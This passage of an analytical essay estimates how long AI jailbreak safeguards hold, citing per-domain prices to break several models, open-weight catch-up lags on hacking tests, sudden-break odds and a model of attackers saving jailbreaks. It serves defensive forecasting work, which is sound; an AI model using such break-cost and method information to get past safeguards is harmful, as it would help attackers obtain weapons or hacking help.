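Timm and colleagues include r because they treat ten versions of one trick as a single weakness, which should be harder to find than ten separate ones. This is debatable for the attacker they describe, who draws at random from a fixed pool and is just as likely to pick one of ten similar jailbreaks as one of ten different ones.

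A second modelled attacker, called "blind" in the paper, skips the short test and runs all 103 requests on every combination. This raises the cost in the invented example from $88 to about $515. The table shows the paper's results for the two models whose safeguards broke.

| Domain | Grok 4.5, short test first | Grok 4.5, blind | Gemini 3.1 Pro, short test first | Gemini 3.1 Pro, blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
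| Chemical | $102 | $719 | $307 | $3,300 |
| Biological | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $838 | $393 | $2,800 |
| Explosives | $164 | $925 | $316 | $1,900 |
| Cyber | $206 | $954 | $581 | $6,200 |

For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the price is over $14,200 in every domain.

Biology was the exception, as it was in the UK institute's tests. Testers found no universal jailbreak for it in Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, although both models were cheap to break in the other four domains. Grok's overall break cost of $58 would have underestimated the cost for biological misuse by a factor of more than 200.

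Strict grading may explain part of this. Three automated graders had to approve each answer, and people who checked the grading found that it had missed 24% of the real successes overall and 33% of those in biology. If the misses were spread evenly, a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would score about 67%, below the 75% needed to pass. The misses cannot have been spread quite that evenly, because ten expert-built jailbreaks passed the biology test on Grok 4.3, the previous version. But some jailbreaks that worked well enough for an attacker may still have failed the test.

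The $14,200 figure comes from the same rule of thumb as the estimate for Anthropic's competition. When no combination works, W would be zero and the price infinite, so Timm and colleagues set W to about three. The result is a minimum price, with 95% confidence, for someone who searches as they did. Trying more combinations without success would have produced a higher figure, so it can't show whether Fable 5 is harder to break than GPT-5.6 Sol, or whether either is harder to break in biology than Grok 4.5.

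The price of breaking a safeguard also depends a good deal on the choice of attacker. For Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* gives a simple average price of $24, while an attacker who starts with a short test pays $206 and a blind attacker pays $954. All three figures describe the model in the same week. With a six-month cost-halving time, the formula for attainable life gives almost 32 more months at $954 than at $24. The ranking of the models stayed the same under every setting that Timm and colleagues tried.

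These prices cover only queries, not labor, and assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit. An hour of skilled work could easily cost more than the whole search on Grok. Someone without the toolkit would have to build one or work by hand. An experienced attacker would need to try far fewer combinations, perhaps only two or three. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, 231 of the 500 combinations that an experienced red-teamer put together were universal jailbreaks in at least one domain, compared with 18 of the 1,000 random ones.

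Rohin Shah, who directs AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, told WIRED that nobody should treat the results as a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's safety, because some jailbreaks are more severe than others. The leaderboard's graders check whether an answer is specific and relevant, but not whether it is correct or how much it would help someone cause harm.

The clean result for Fable 5 also depends on when FAR.AI tested it, which was the week of 13 July, after Anthropic had put the model back on sale with a stricter cyber filter. *The state of the art in AI model jailbreaks* (Wilson, 2026) described outsiders getting past at least some of the model's restrictions within about a week of its release in June. The two findings are compatible because both the attacks and the safeguards were different. For the models that did break, the July prices are already out of date. With a six-month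 halving time, a price from mid-July would have fallen by about 40% by early December, unless the company had improved its filters.

### From one version to the next

A new model can have the same weaknesses as its predecessor. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, through its developer's service. The model refused every harmful request made directly. But a jailbreak that someone had posted on social media for the previous model, DeepSeek-V3.2, worked without changes on 100% of the requests.

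Using the public jailbreak on V4-Pro took about 15 minutes. Two other attacks took about 45 and 150 minutes and each succeeded on 99.6% of requests, so the extra time didn't help. The jailbroken model also kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding. V4-Pro took little effort to break because someone had already done the work on V3.2. An attack developed for a new model could also work on an older one that is still in service, which would make the older model easier to break with little extra work, but Struppek and colleagues did not test this.

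A new version's safeguards can also improve in one domain without improving in the others. Timm and colleagues found ten expert-built universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, they found about as many as before or more, and their random search found more overall.

In *Robustness Over Time*, Liu, Cong and colleagues (2026) ran three automated jailbreak methods against dated releases of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o and recorded how often each release refused. Among the GPT-4o releases tested, the latest was the most resistant. But GPT-3.5's January 2024 release was less resistant than its November 2023 release, and GPT-4's April 2024 release was less resistant to all three methods than its January 2024 release. GPT-4's June 2023 release, which OpenAI later scheduled for shutdown in October 2026, refused only about 54% of forbidden questions even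 without a jailbreak.

These comparisons help a customer decide whether to upgrade. They can't show how long an unchanged model's safeguards will hold, because they test different models against the same attacks instead of testing one model against newer attacks.

### Attacking the same version again

Part of Liu and colleagues' study came close to such a test. Starting in January 2024, they tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 every week. They did not have time to repeat every attack weekly, so they left out the jailbreaks and used only texts altered to make a model misclassify them. GPT-4's scores barely moved, but GPT-3.5's changed noticeably in mid-February, when OpenAI switched the general name "gpt-3.5-turbo" to a newer version.

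GPT-4's results stayed flat, as one would expect when neither the model's weights nor the attacks changed from week to week. Repeating the same attacks is a good way to notice that a provider has altered something, as the jump in GPT-3.5's scores shows. But it would not reveal that somebody had just broken the model's safeguards with a new method.

The security company F5 scores named models against attacks in its monthly *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* (2026), but the small changes in security scores between editions may have nothing to do with safeguards ageing. In the August edition, Claude Opus 5 has a security score of 94.68 and Claude Sonnet 5 has 97.62. In a later edition, Opus 5 has fallen to 93.05 and Sonnet 5 has risen to 98.00. Sonnet 5's average performance score, however, drops from 41.7% to 23.2% between the same two editions. A frozen model is unlikely to have lost almost half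 its ability, so F5 had probably changed at least some of its tests.

None of these studies measures the break cost of one frozen version on two dates, using the best attacks available on each date, and there may be no published study that does. The evidence therefore gives C for a few models on one date each, but no direct measurement of how fast C falls.

FAR.AI already has most of what such a study needs: a fixed pool of attacks, a way to price them, and the cost of breaking Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in July 2026. It plans to update its methods and to test new models as they appear. If it also retested those two models every few months, it could run the July pool alongside the newest attacks. A change in the cost of breaking a model with the July pool would show that its developer had altered the safeguards. If that cost stayed the same while the newest attacks became cheaper, the drop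 would come from improved attacks, and a forecaster could use it to calculate the cost-halving time.

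## How quickly open-weight models catch up

Nobody has directly measured how fast the break cost of an unchanged model falls, but several groups have measured how fast open-weight models improve. A better open-weight model shortens the attainable life of a closed model's safeguards because attackers can use it to help break them. It also shortens the required life because attackers can use it in place of the closed model.

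Suppose a new closed model is 12 points ahead of the best open-weight model on some index. If open-weight models gain two points a month, they catch up in six months, so the closed model's safeguards need to hold for six months. If they gain four points a month, the safeguards need to hold for only three. If the break cost depended only on how good the attackers' models are, this faster progress would also halve the cost-halving time, and an attainable life of 30 months would become 15. The safeguards would still hold five times as long as needed. In practice, the needed and attainable lives do not shrink by the same proportion, because new attack methods also lower the break cost and attackers need time to switch models.

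### The UK institute's cyber tests

The most detailed comparison is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the UK AI Security Institute published in July 2026. The institute tested two Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2. For each, it looked for a closed model with similar results and counted the months between the two releases.

The first test consisted of 70 short tasks in areas such as finding software flaws, web hacking and cryptography. The institute rated 18 as suitable for someone with a technical background but little security experience, 25 for an apprentice, 19 for a practitioner and eight for an expert with at least ten years' experience. Models had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per attempt. At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2, released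 in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

In the second test, models attacked simulated computer networks. One of these, "The Last Ones", represents a company network of about 20 machines. Breaking into it completely takes 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the leading models in hacking. DeepSeek V4-Pro therefore lagged the leading models by more than seven months on this network, although the institute's summary gives a lag of four to seven months for both it and GLM-5.2.

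The institute had measured a lag of six to ten months in internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The lag has probably narrowed since then. The institute treats the network results as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has few networks. It also cannot tell whether a model that stalls lacks hacking skill or has trouble keeping a long plan going. The networks have no active defenders. The institute probably underestimates the open-weight models slightly because it did not tune its setup to get the most out of them. The study covers only hacking, and it does not show whether open-weight models will repeat the large jump that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

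The open-weight models were much cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on a network cost about $85 with either Claude Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The institute also compared costs on the short tasks that both models in a pair always solved. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task, against $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, against $12.50 for Opus 4.5. (The institute ran the open-weight models through other hosts, so its actual costs may have differed.)

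The attacker with $2,000 in the earlier example could buy 23 of these network runs with Opus, 43 with GLM-5.2 or almost 1,700 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. More tries make an attack more likely to succeed, so a cheap model can work better than a more capable one. In a jailbreak search, however, a cheaper attacking model doesn't reduce what the target's provider charges for each query.

### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

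Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. A joint assessment by the British institute and its US counterpart (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026) found that Kimi K3 was better at hacking than GLM-5.2 but well behind the leading US models. The institutes used ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, while the leading US models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The US models managed to run arbitrary code on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 did so on none.

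On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading US models. It completed the whole attack in one run out of ten, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven. Whether Kimi K3 had caught up on this test therefore depends on whether catching up requires one success or reliable success. The two institutes did not convert their results into a lag in months. They tested the US models with safeguards switched off, which is the right comparison for estimating the required life of the safeguards, because an attacker who breaks them hopes to get that level of help.

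GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August, came much closer to the leading models. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) compared it with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April but offered only to selected defenders because of its hacking skills. According to *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026), GLM-5.3 built a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, and Mythos Preview in 56. These figures count attempts, while the joint assessment counted tasks. On a second test, GLM-5.3 scored 4% and Mythos Preview 6%, while Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 scored zero. By these results, an open-weight model nearly matched Mythos Preview about four months after Anthropic announced it.

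Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but other tests also found GLM-5.3 unusually capable. The security company Irregular gave it 13 multi-stage attack scenarios, and it completed three at least once. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that this was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model. Irregular first saw a similar progression in closed models with GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, eight months before GLM-5.3.

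### How the method changes the answer

The results for GLM-5.2 show how much the lag depends on the test. Besides the UK institute, CAISI tested the model's hacking skills and overall capability. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used an index that the company Artificial Analysis builds from several difficult benchmarks. In each case, the lag is the time since the release of the closed model that GLM-5.2 matched.

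| Test | Closed model that GLM-5.2 matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| UK short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| US cyber tests | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| US overall assessment | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| UK simulated networks | Claude Opus 4.5 | almost 7 months |

Matching release dates in this way gives the lag of one model on one day. The research group Epoch AI instead averaged the lag over many days, using an index that combines many benchmarks into one scale. For every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months.

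This rule favors open-weight models. Epoch AI recalculated the index many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and counted an open-weight model as caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the samples. If the open-weight model must have the higher score, the lag grows to six months. The average gap in scores was eight points, which Epoch AI compares to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those models more than eight months apart, so catching up from eight points behind may take longer than either estimate of the lag suggests.

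Epoch AI gives two reasons why even the stricter figure may be too low. Leading companies don't always release their best models, and open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers concentrate on the public ones. *How far behind are open models?* found that open models were four to six months behind on nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on eight private ones.

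Another approach measures a model's time horizon, the length of the tasks it can complete, judged by how long they would take a human expert. According to The Decoder, Lyptus Research applied this method to 291 hacking tasks and found that open models were about 5.7 months behind the best closed models. The time horizon has also doubled about every 5.7 months since 2024, so open models could complete tasks roughly half as long as the best closed models could.

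The same study found that GPT-5.3 Codex's time horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours with a budget of ten million tokens instead of two million. That is 1.76 doublings, or about ten months of progress at the recent rate. If open-weight models gain as much from a bigger budget, an attacker could more than make up the lag by using five times as many tokens, which are cheap for open-weight models.

The lag also differs between subjects, but not in a consistent direction. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 was closer to the leaders in hacking than overall. Kimi K3 did well on general benchmarks but poorly at hacking. The Decoder suggests that Kimi K3 may owe much of its general ability to distillation, or training a model on another model's answers. The US science adviser Michael Kratsios has accused its developer, Moonshot, of doing this with Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests,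 so the answers Moonshot could collect would contain little about hacking. If this explanation is right, safeguards on closed models also slow open-weight competitors, and breaking those safeguards could shorten the required life for everyone.

Epoch AI's newest estimate for hacking is longer than its general estimate. According to Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, GLM-5.3 scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. The four-month gap between the releases of Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3 may be consistent with this estimate, because Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, counted back from October, about two months after GLM-5.3 became available. A forecaster should count from one release to the other, because the safeguards' required life ends when a substitute becomes available, however long it remains the best one.

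The trend over time is no clearer. The UK institute found that the lag in hacking had narrowed since 2025, but Epoch AI's general estimate rose slightly, from three months for the period up to October 2025 to four months in 2026. Extrapolating such trends is risky. *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Doubleword, 2026) extended the trend on one benchmark and found that the lag would reach zero on that date, though it warned against trusting a single benchmark. On that day, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's new open-weight model, Ergo, 177 days behind.

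A reasonable central estimate is that open-weight models catch up in hacking knowledge in four to seven months. A developer deciding how long safeguards must hold should plan for about ten months, because private tests show longer lags and because underestimating the time needed is more dangerous than overestimating it.

### What the tests leave out

None of these studies measures how good open-weight models are at attacking other models, the skill that matters most for the attainable life. Hacking scores are a poor substitute, because in the Google DeepMind experiment described earlier, GLM-5.3 scored far higher than Kimi K3 on a hacking test but did no better against Gemini 4 Argon. Researchers could measure how far open-weight models lag in this skill by having each new one attack the same frozen target and comparing its success with that of older closed models.

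High scores can also come from memory. Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model remembered the original code, which helped it find the flaws. Such recall would be less useful against a company's private software. But Irregular had seen closed models do the same, so it is unclear whether recall makes the measured lag too short.

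Benchmarks also don't measure how quickly attackers can start using a new model, but for hacking the delay is probably short. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, too many for an ordinary home computer, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card took up to a year to match the leaders. But attackers can also rent access to a large model. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (2026), Ament, Edelman and Barry used GLM-5.3 through commercial providers to attack web browsers, presenting the work as a security exercise, and no provider's safeguards stopped them. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's own safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, and Vonk estimates that removing those safeguards costs about $1,200.

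There is much less evidence about biology, where how long safeguards need to hold may matter most. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the safety organization SaferAI found GLM-5.2 a few months behind the frontier in both biology and hacking, and that the model refused none of SaferAI's tasks. Models with similar scores on biology questions may not be equally useful in a laboratory.

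### The adaptation buffer

In its July study, the UK institute describes a "preparation time" much like the adaptation buffer from the first section, which is the head start defenders have before malicious users can exploit a new capability. During that time, defenders can use the most capable closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have anything as good.

Attackers can get the capability by breaking the closed model's safeguards or by waiting for a free substitute, and the buffer ends as soon as either becomes possible. Measured from the closed model's release,

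adaptation buffer = advance warning + the shorter of attainable life and required life

If a substitute will be usable in six months, safeguards that hold for 30 months give defenders six months, plus whatever warning they had before the release. Safeguards that hold for one month give them only one. Making the safeguards hold for six months instead of one therefore gives defenders five more months, but making them hold longer than that adds nothing.

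Mythos Preview is a recent example. Anthropic limited access to trusted defenders through Project Glasswing, and Fasano and colleagues report that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. About four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, anyone could download GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reported that Z.ai had security partners test the model for two weeks before it released the weights.

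Mozilla publishes the code of its security fixes before the corrected version of Firefox reaches users, so an attacker can work out the flaw from the fix and exploit it in the meantime. Ament and colleagues showed that GLM-5.3 could do this for all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October 2026. For each, it built a web page that could read files from a visitor's computer, at a cost of about $1,000 in computing. It had up to 48 hours for each version, and its fastest attempt took 12 hours.

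The low price excludes preparation. The researchers spent more than $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, and about the same on Chrome without success. The attacks on the most recent Firefox versions also relied on a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed on 27 October after the researchers reported it. Defenders can still make attacks harder after the buffer has ended, but the buffer would have helped them more if their fixes had reached users faster.

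### Whether a delay of months is worth having

Uren (2026) argued in June that progress in open-weight models had made the debate over restricting Mythos moot. The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) had just urged organizations to prepare for AI-assisted attacks, and Uren took this to mean that the agencies no longer thought it possible to keep such capabilities from malicious users. GLM-5.3 appeared two months later. Strict safeguards also block some legitimate work for as long as they are in place. If a free model will offer the same help in seven months, a developer gains little by making safeguards against hacking requests last 30 months.

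That is a good argument against making safeguards last through the final 23 months, but not against having them for the first seven. Without restrictions on Mythos Preview, attackers could have looked for the same 10,000 vulnerabilities at the same time as the defenders. The benefit also recurs with each new leading model that has capabilities no open-weight model has yet matched. Developers therefore need strong safeguards on release day more than safeguards that last for years.

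A delay of a few months before open-weight models catch up may still be too short for some defenders. Papadatos, who criticizes the open release of dangerous capabilities, is quoted in The Next Web as saying that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Open-weight models also help defenders. Hugging Face, which hosts such models, used GLM-5.2 to defend itself against an intrusion by OpenAI's models. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, expects the same systems to stop many more attacks, but Papadatos considers this overstated. Under either view, there is reason to value the delay, because slow organizations have the most to gain from each extra month.

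Open-weight models may have caught up with an old model long ago. The business in the first section built its assistant on the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. By December 2024, the open-weight model DeepSeek V3 had roughly matched GPT-4o on benchmarks chosen by SemiAnalysis, so people who wanted only GPT-4o's general knowledge have had a free alternative for about two years. OpenAI will keep serving the August version until January 2027, but that version's safeguards now matter mainly where a business has given the model access to something an attacker wants.

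## Working out a lifetime and its error bars

The formula for attainable life uses a break cost, an attacker budget and a cost-halving time, and its result matters only when compared with the required life. The table lists the best available value for each, along with the yearly chance of a sudden break, which the formula leaves out.

| Input | Best available value | Spread | Weakest point |
|---|---|---|---|
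| Break cost | $102 to $581 for two weaker models, except in biology; over $14,200 for two stronger ones | More than a hundredfold between models | Covers only queries, and only one way of searching |
| Attacker budget | Less than $30,000 for a novice | Unknown | A definition, not a measurement |
| Cost-halving time | No direct measurement | Perhaps 3 to 12 months | Rests on analogies |
| Required life, hacking help | 4 to 7 months | 3 to 10 months | Rests on benchmarks, not real attacks |
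| Required life, attacks on an agent | Remaining time in deployment | 29 and 40 months in total for two OpenAI versions | The business may change its plans |
| Yearly chance of a sudden break | No direct measurement | Almost anything | Very few recorded cases |

The minimum of $14,200 comes from searches that found nothing, and such a minimum can be far too high. Timm and colleagues also found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, the predecessor of GPT-5.6 Sol. Yet the UK institute's testers had found one in April within six hours, which is $1,200 of labor at $200 an hour. OpenAI may have improved its filters in between, but the institute's experts were also free to search in ways the leaderboard left out.

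Fable 5 is a similar case. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) recorded 477 successes against it with a single automated method that adapts to the target's responses, a type of method that Timm and colleagues excluded. More than half of the successes came at the method's first step. The two results are compatible, because getting an answer to one request is much easier than finding a universal jailbreak. But they show how much the measured difficulty of breaking a model's safeguards depends on the test.

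The estimated lifetime also depends on how an attacker's resources are counted, a problem cryptographers share. *GAUGE* (Gupta and Rana, 2026) compared ML-KEM-768, a post-quantum system, with the 192-bit AES key it is supposed to match. ML-KEM-768 was 6 bits weaker if only computing time counts, and 126 bits stronger if memory is weighted equally with time. Gupta and Rana keep this uncertainty separate from the uncertainty about how fast attacks improve.

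A forecaster should do the same with safeguards and make the calculation for one kind of attacker, since an average of the prices that different attackers would pay describes none of them. The attacker's budget is also partly a choice, because a developer can decide whom the safeguards are meant to stop.

### Looking for the cost-halving time

The cost-halving time is the least certain input and affects the answer most. If the break cost is 32 times the attacker budget, the attainable life is 15 months with a cost-halving time of three months, 30 months with six, and 60 months with twelve.

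Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) came closest to a direct measurement in *JailbreaksOverTime*. They collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 ordinary requests dated from February to December 2023, trained a jailbreak detector on the first month, and left it unchanged. Over nine months, the share of jailbreaks that the detector missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. Someone picking jailbreaks at random from those in circulation would have needed about 500 tries to get one past the detector at the beginning and about 18 at the end. The number of tries needed therefore halved 4.8 times in nine months, or once every 1.9 months.

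This is probably too fast for a well-defended model today. The detector was trained on only one month of jailbreaks, when the field was new. It was also a single layer of defence, and getting past it did not guarantee a harmful answer from the model behind it. But Piet and colleagues assumed that attackers neither knew about the detector nor tried to evade it. Attackers who tried might have got past it sooner.

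The capability-gap curve can also be used to estimate how fast the break cost falls, if one assumes that it falls in proportion as the odds of success rise. If the best open-weight attacker's MMLU-Pro score rises from 0.62 to 0.80 in a year, then with the median slope that Panfilov and colleagues found, the odds of success double 2.2 times, so the break cost halves every 5.4 months. With the slope for o3, it halves about every nine months. New attack methods would shorten both halving times. Cheaper computing might not shorten them by much, at least for some methods. In the red-team study of Fable 5, the yield of new successes had fallen sharply by the third step, so paying for more steps would have gained an attacker little.

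Estimates from cryptography also vary widely. Under Lenstra and Verheul's assumptions, attackers' effective capability against RSA doubles about every eight months. Gupta and Rana measured a much faster change in lattice sieving, the main attack on systems such as ML-KEM. The estimated work it requires fell by 9.79 bits a year over an eight-year window, halving about every five weeks.

Three to twelve months is a reasonable working range for how long safeguards will hold. This range is a judgment, not a confidence interval, and a particular model's safeguards could fail sooner.

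### When a sudden break comes first

So far the break cost falls smoothly. Suppose there is also a 50% chance each year that someone discovers a new kind of attack that brings the cost below the attacker budget at once. The chance that no such break has happened after t months is

0.5^(t/12)

The safeguards then have about a 42% chance of lasting 15 months, an 18% chance of lasting 30 months, and a 3% chance of lasting 60 months. Their median life cannot exceed 12 months, however slowly the break cost falls, because a sudden break has a 50% chance of ending it by then. The next table repeats the calculation for other yearly chances of a sudden break.

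| Yearly chance of a sudden break | Survives to 15 months | Survives to 30 months | Survives to 60 months | Median life is at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88% | 77% | 59% | 79 months |
| 20% | 76% | 57% | 33% | 37 months |
| 50% | 42% | 18% | 3% | 12 months |
| 80% | 13% | 2% | under 0.1% | 5 months |

When the yearly chance of a sudden break is 50%, slowing the gradual fall in break cost or starting from a higher one does little to extend the average life. Lengthening the cost-halving time from three months to twelve quadruples the formula's predicted life but raises the average only from 10 months to 17. With a six-month halving time, raising the break cost from 32 to 1,024 times the budget increases the average from 14 months to 17. If the developer instead left the break cost at 32 times the budget and reduced the yearly chance of a sudden break to 20%, the average would rise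 from 14 months to 23. To be 90% confident that safeguards will hold for ten months, a developer would need a yearly chance below 12%, even if the break cost never fell gradually.

Some new attacks shorten the safeguards' life without ending it immediately. Suppose the break cost starts at 32 times the budget and halves every six months, and after six months someone publishes a method that makes jailbreaks eight times cheaper. The cost drops from 16 times the budget to twice the budget, so the safeguards last another six months, for a total of 12 months instead of 30. A higher break cost on release day does help against jumps of this size, because the cost then has further to fall before it reaches the budget.

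In February 2026, UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported an automated attack that took months to develop and then broke Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers for about $330 a run. People had previously spent over 3,700 hours testing the same defence, with one full success. At $200 an hour, that testing would have cost $740,000, more than 2,000 times the price of a run.

The drop was much smaller for anyone who did not already have the method. A researcher at a leading AI company needed several weeks to reproduce it, even with UK AISI's help. If that means four weeks of full-time work, the labor would cost $32,000, which is still a 23-fold drop from $740,000 and would use up most of a 32-fold margin. But UK AISI ran the attack on accounts exempt from bans, and an ordinary customer would probably have lost access.

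It is very hard to say how often such breaks happen. This one came about a year after Anthropic published the defence. Counting it as one sudden break in one year gives a 95% confidence interval for the yearly chance of a break that runs from about 2.5% to over 99%. Even this interval overstates how much we know, because the case is in the sample only because the break happened. The 50% in the example is an assumption that the evidence neither supports nor rules out.

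The rate could also rise as AI takes over more of the search. *Claudini* (2026) describes AI agents that wrote and tested new attack algorithms in a loop. Against an open-weight filter model from OpenAI, the best existing algorithm succeeded on 47.5% of 40 test requests about weapons of mass destruction, and the best new one on 80%. The agents needed access to a model's weights, which attackers of a closed model do not have. Most of their gains came from recombining and tuning known methods, and agents that started without a library of these methods did much worse. These results look more like faster gradual progress than a run of sudden breaks. But the main agent used Claude Opus 4.6, and stronger models have come out since.

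### How long software flaws stay hidden

Better evidence on a similar question comes from software security. A zero-day is a flaw with no publicly released fix. Attackers value zero-days because they can exploit them even against organizations that install every update. For the RAND Corporation study *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) obtained records of more than 200 such flaws and the programs that exploit them, dating from 2002 to 2016, from a private research group that the study calls BUSBY. They could analyse how long 127 of the flaws lasted before someone else found and disclosed them.

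Many of the flaws were still secret when the study ended. Leaving them out would make flaws look shorter-lived than they are, because the longest-lived ones are the most likely to be missing. Treating them as if they had become public on the last day would also make lifetimes look too short. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use for patients who are still alive at the end of a trial, avoids both errors by counting each case for as long as it was observed.

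The same method would work for frozen models. Suppose that researchers follow ten versions. One breaks after six months, so the estimated chance of surviving six months is 9/10. After eight months, the developer retires two others that nobody has broken. When another version breaks after 12 months, only seven are still under observation, so the estimate becomes 9/10 × 6/7, or 77%. Counting the retired versions as survivors would have given 80%, and ignoring them altogether would have given 75%. In general, the Kaplan-Meier estimate is

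S(t) = product of (1 − d/n) over all the break dates up to t

where d is the number of versions that break on a date and n is the number under observation just before it.

Ablon and Bogart estimated by this method that half of the flaws stayed secret for at least 5.07 years (95% confidence interval 3.71 to 7.55). A quarter became public within 1.51 years, and a quarter stayed secret for more than 9.53. To calculate an average, they had to extend the curve beyond the end of their data, so they assumed that a flaw that is still secret has the same chance of becoming public each year. This gave an average of 6.9 years (5.39 to 8.84). The assumption fits long lifetimes better than short ones. It implies that a quarter of flaws last more than 9.6 years, which is close to the estimate of 9.53, but that the first quarter take two years to become public, rather than 1.51.

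An average life of 6.9 years means that a flaw has about a 13.5% chance of becoming public in any given year. The study is better known for a lower figure: others discover about 5.7% of a stockpile in a year. That figure is the median of the yearly shares over the 14 years, which varied a great deal. A constant rate of 5.7% a year would imply a median life of almost 12 years instead of five.

A language model may have several weaknesses, and an attacker needs only one, so the rate for a single flaw can understate the risk. If a frozen model had five independent weaknesses, each with a 13.5% chance of becoming public in a year, the chance of at least one becoming public that year would be 52%. The assumed 50% a year is therefore not extreme, even if model weaknesses become public no faster than software flaws.

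That pace may be wrong for jailbreaks, however, partly because disclosure has a different effect. When a software flaw becomes public, the vendor usually fixes it, which protects users who update. Nobody can fix the weights of a frozen model, so when a weakness in them becomes public, more attackers can use it unless the filters stop them. Two groups of flaws in the study are closer to this situation. Thirteen were "immortal" because vendors no longer maintained the products they were in. Another 21 had disappeared from the latest version when programmers revised the code for other reasons, but still worked on older versions. Ablon and Bogart left both groups out of the survival estimates.

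Another difference is that finding BUSBY's flaws took specialists, whereas anyone with an account can try to jailbreak a chatbot. AI agents may also tend to find the same things. In *Claudini*, the two best agents used models from different companies, Claude Opus 4.6 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, but independently arrived at the same idea for an attack. If this is typical, a jailbreak that one group has found will stay private for much less than five years.

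The flaws also come from a single group with its own way of working. BUSBY bought nine of its exploits from outsiders, and the seven that later became public lasted only about 1.4 years on average. Ablon and Bogart compared flaws by type, platform and several other features and found none that reliably predicted a long or short life, though with only 127 cases they could have missed a real difference.

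For frozen models, the method is more useful than the numbers. Researchers could record each version's release date and the date of the first universal jailbreak within a stated budget. However, the Kaplan-Meier method assumes that cases that drop out of observation would have fared like the rest. If a developer retires versions because their safeguards are weakening, the estimate will overstate how long safeguards last.

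### Attackers who save their jailbreaks

The attacks developers see may also be weaker than the ones that exist. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* gives a simple model of why this could happen. Someone who has found a jailbreak can use it now or save it for a more capable model, which would be more useful to them. Using it makes it easier for the developer to notice and fix. But waiting is also risky, because someone else may report it or it may not work on later models.

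In this model, h is the half-life of the jailbreak, not the cost-halving time. After a delay of Δ months, the jailbreak still works with probability 2^(−Δ/h). The capability of the best models doubles every τ months, and each doubling adds the same amount to what the attacker can gain. If using the jailbreak today is worth 1, the expected value of waiting is

U(Δ) = 2^(−Δ/h) × (1 + Δ/τ)

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best delay,

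Δ* = h/ln 2 − τ

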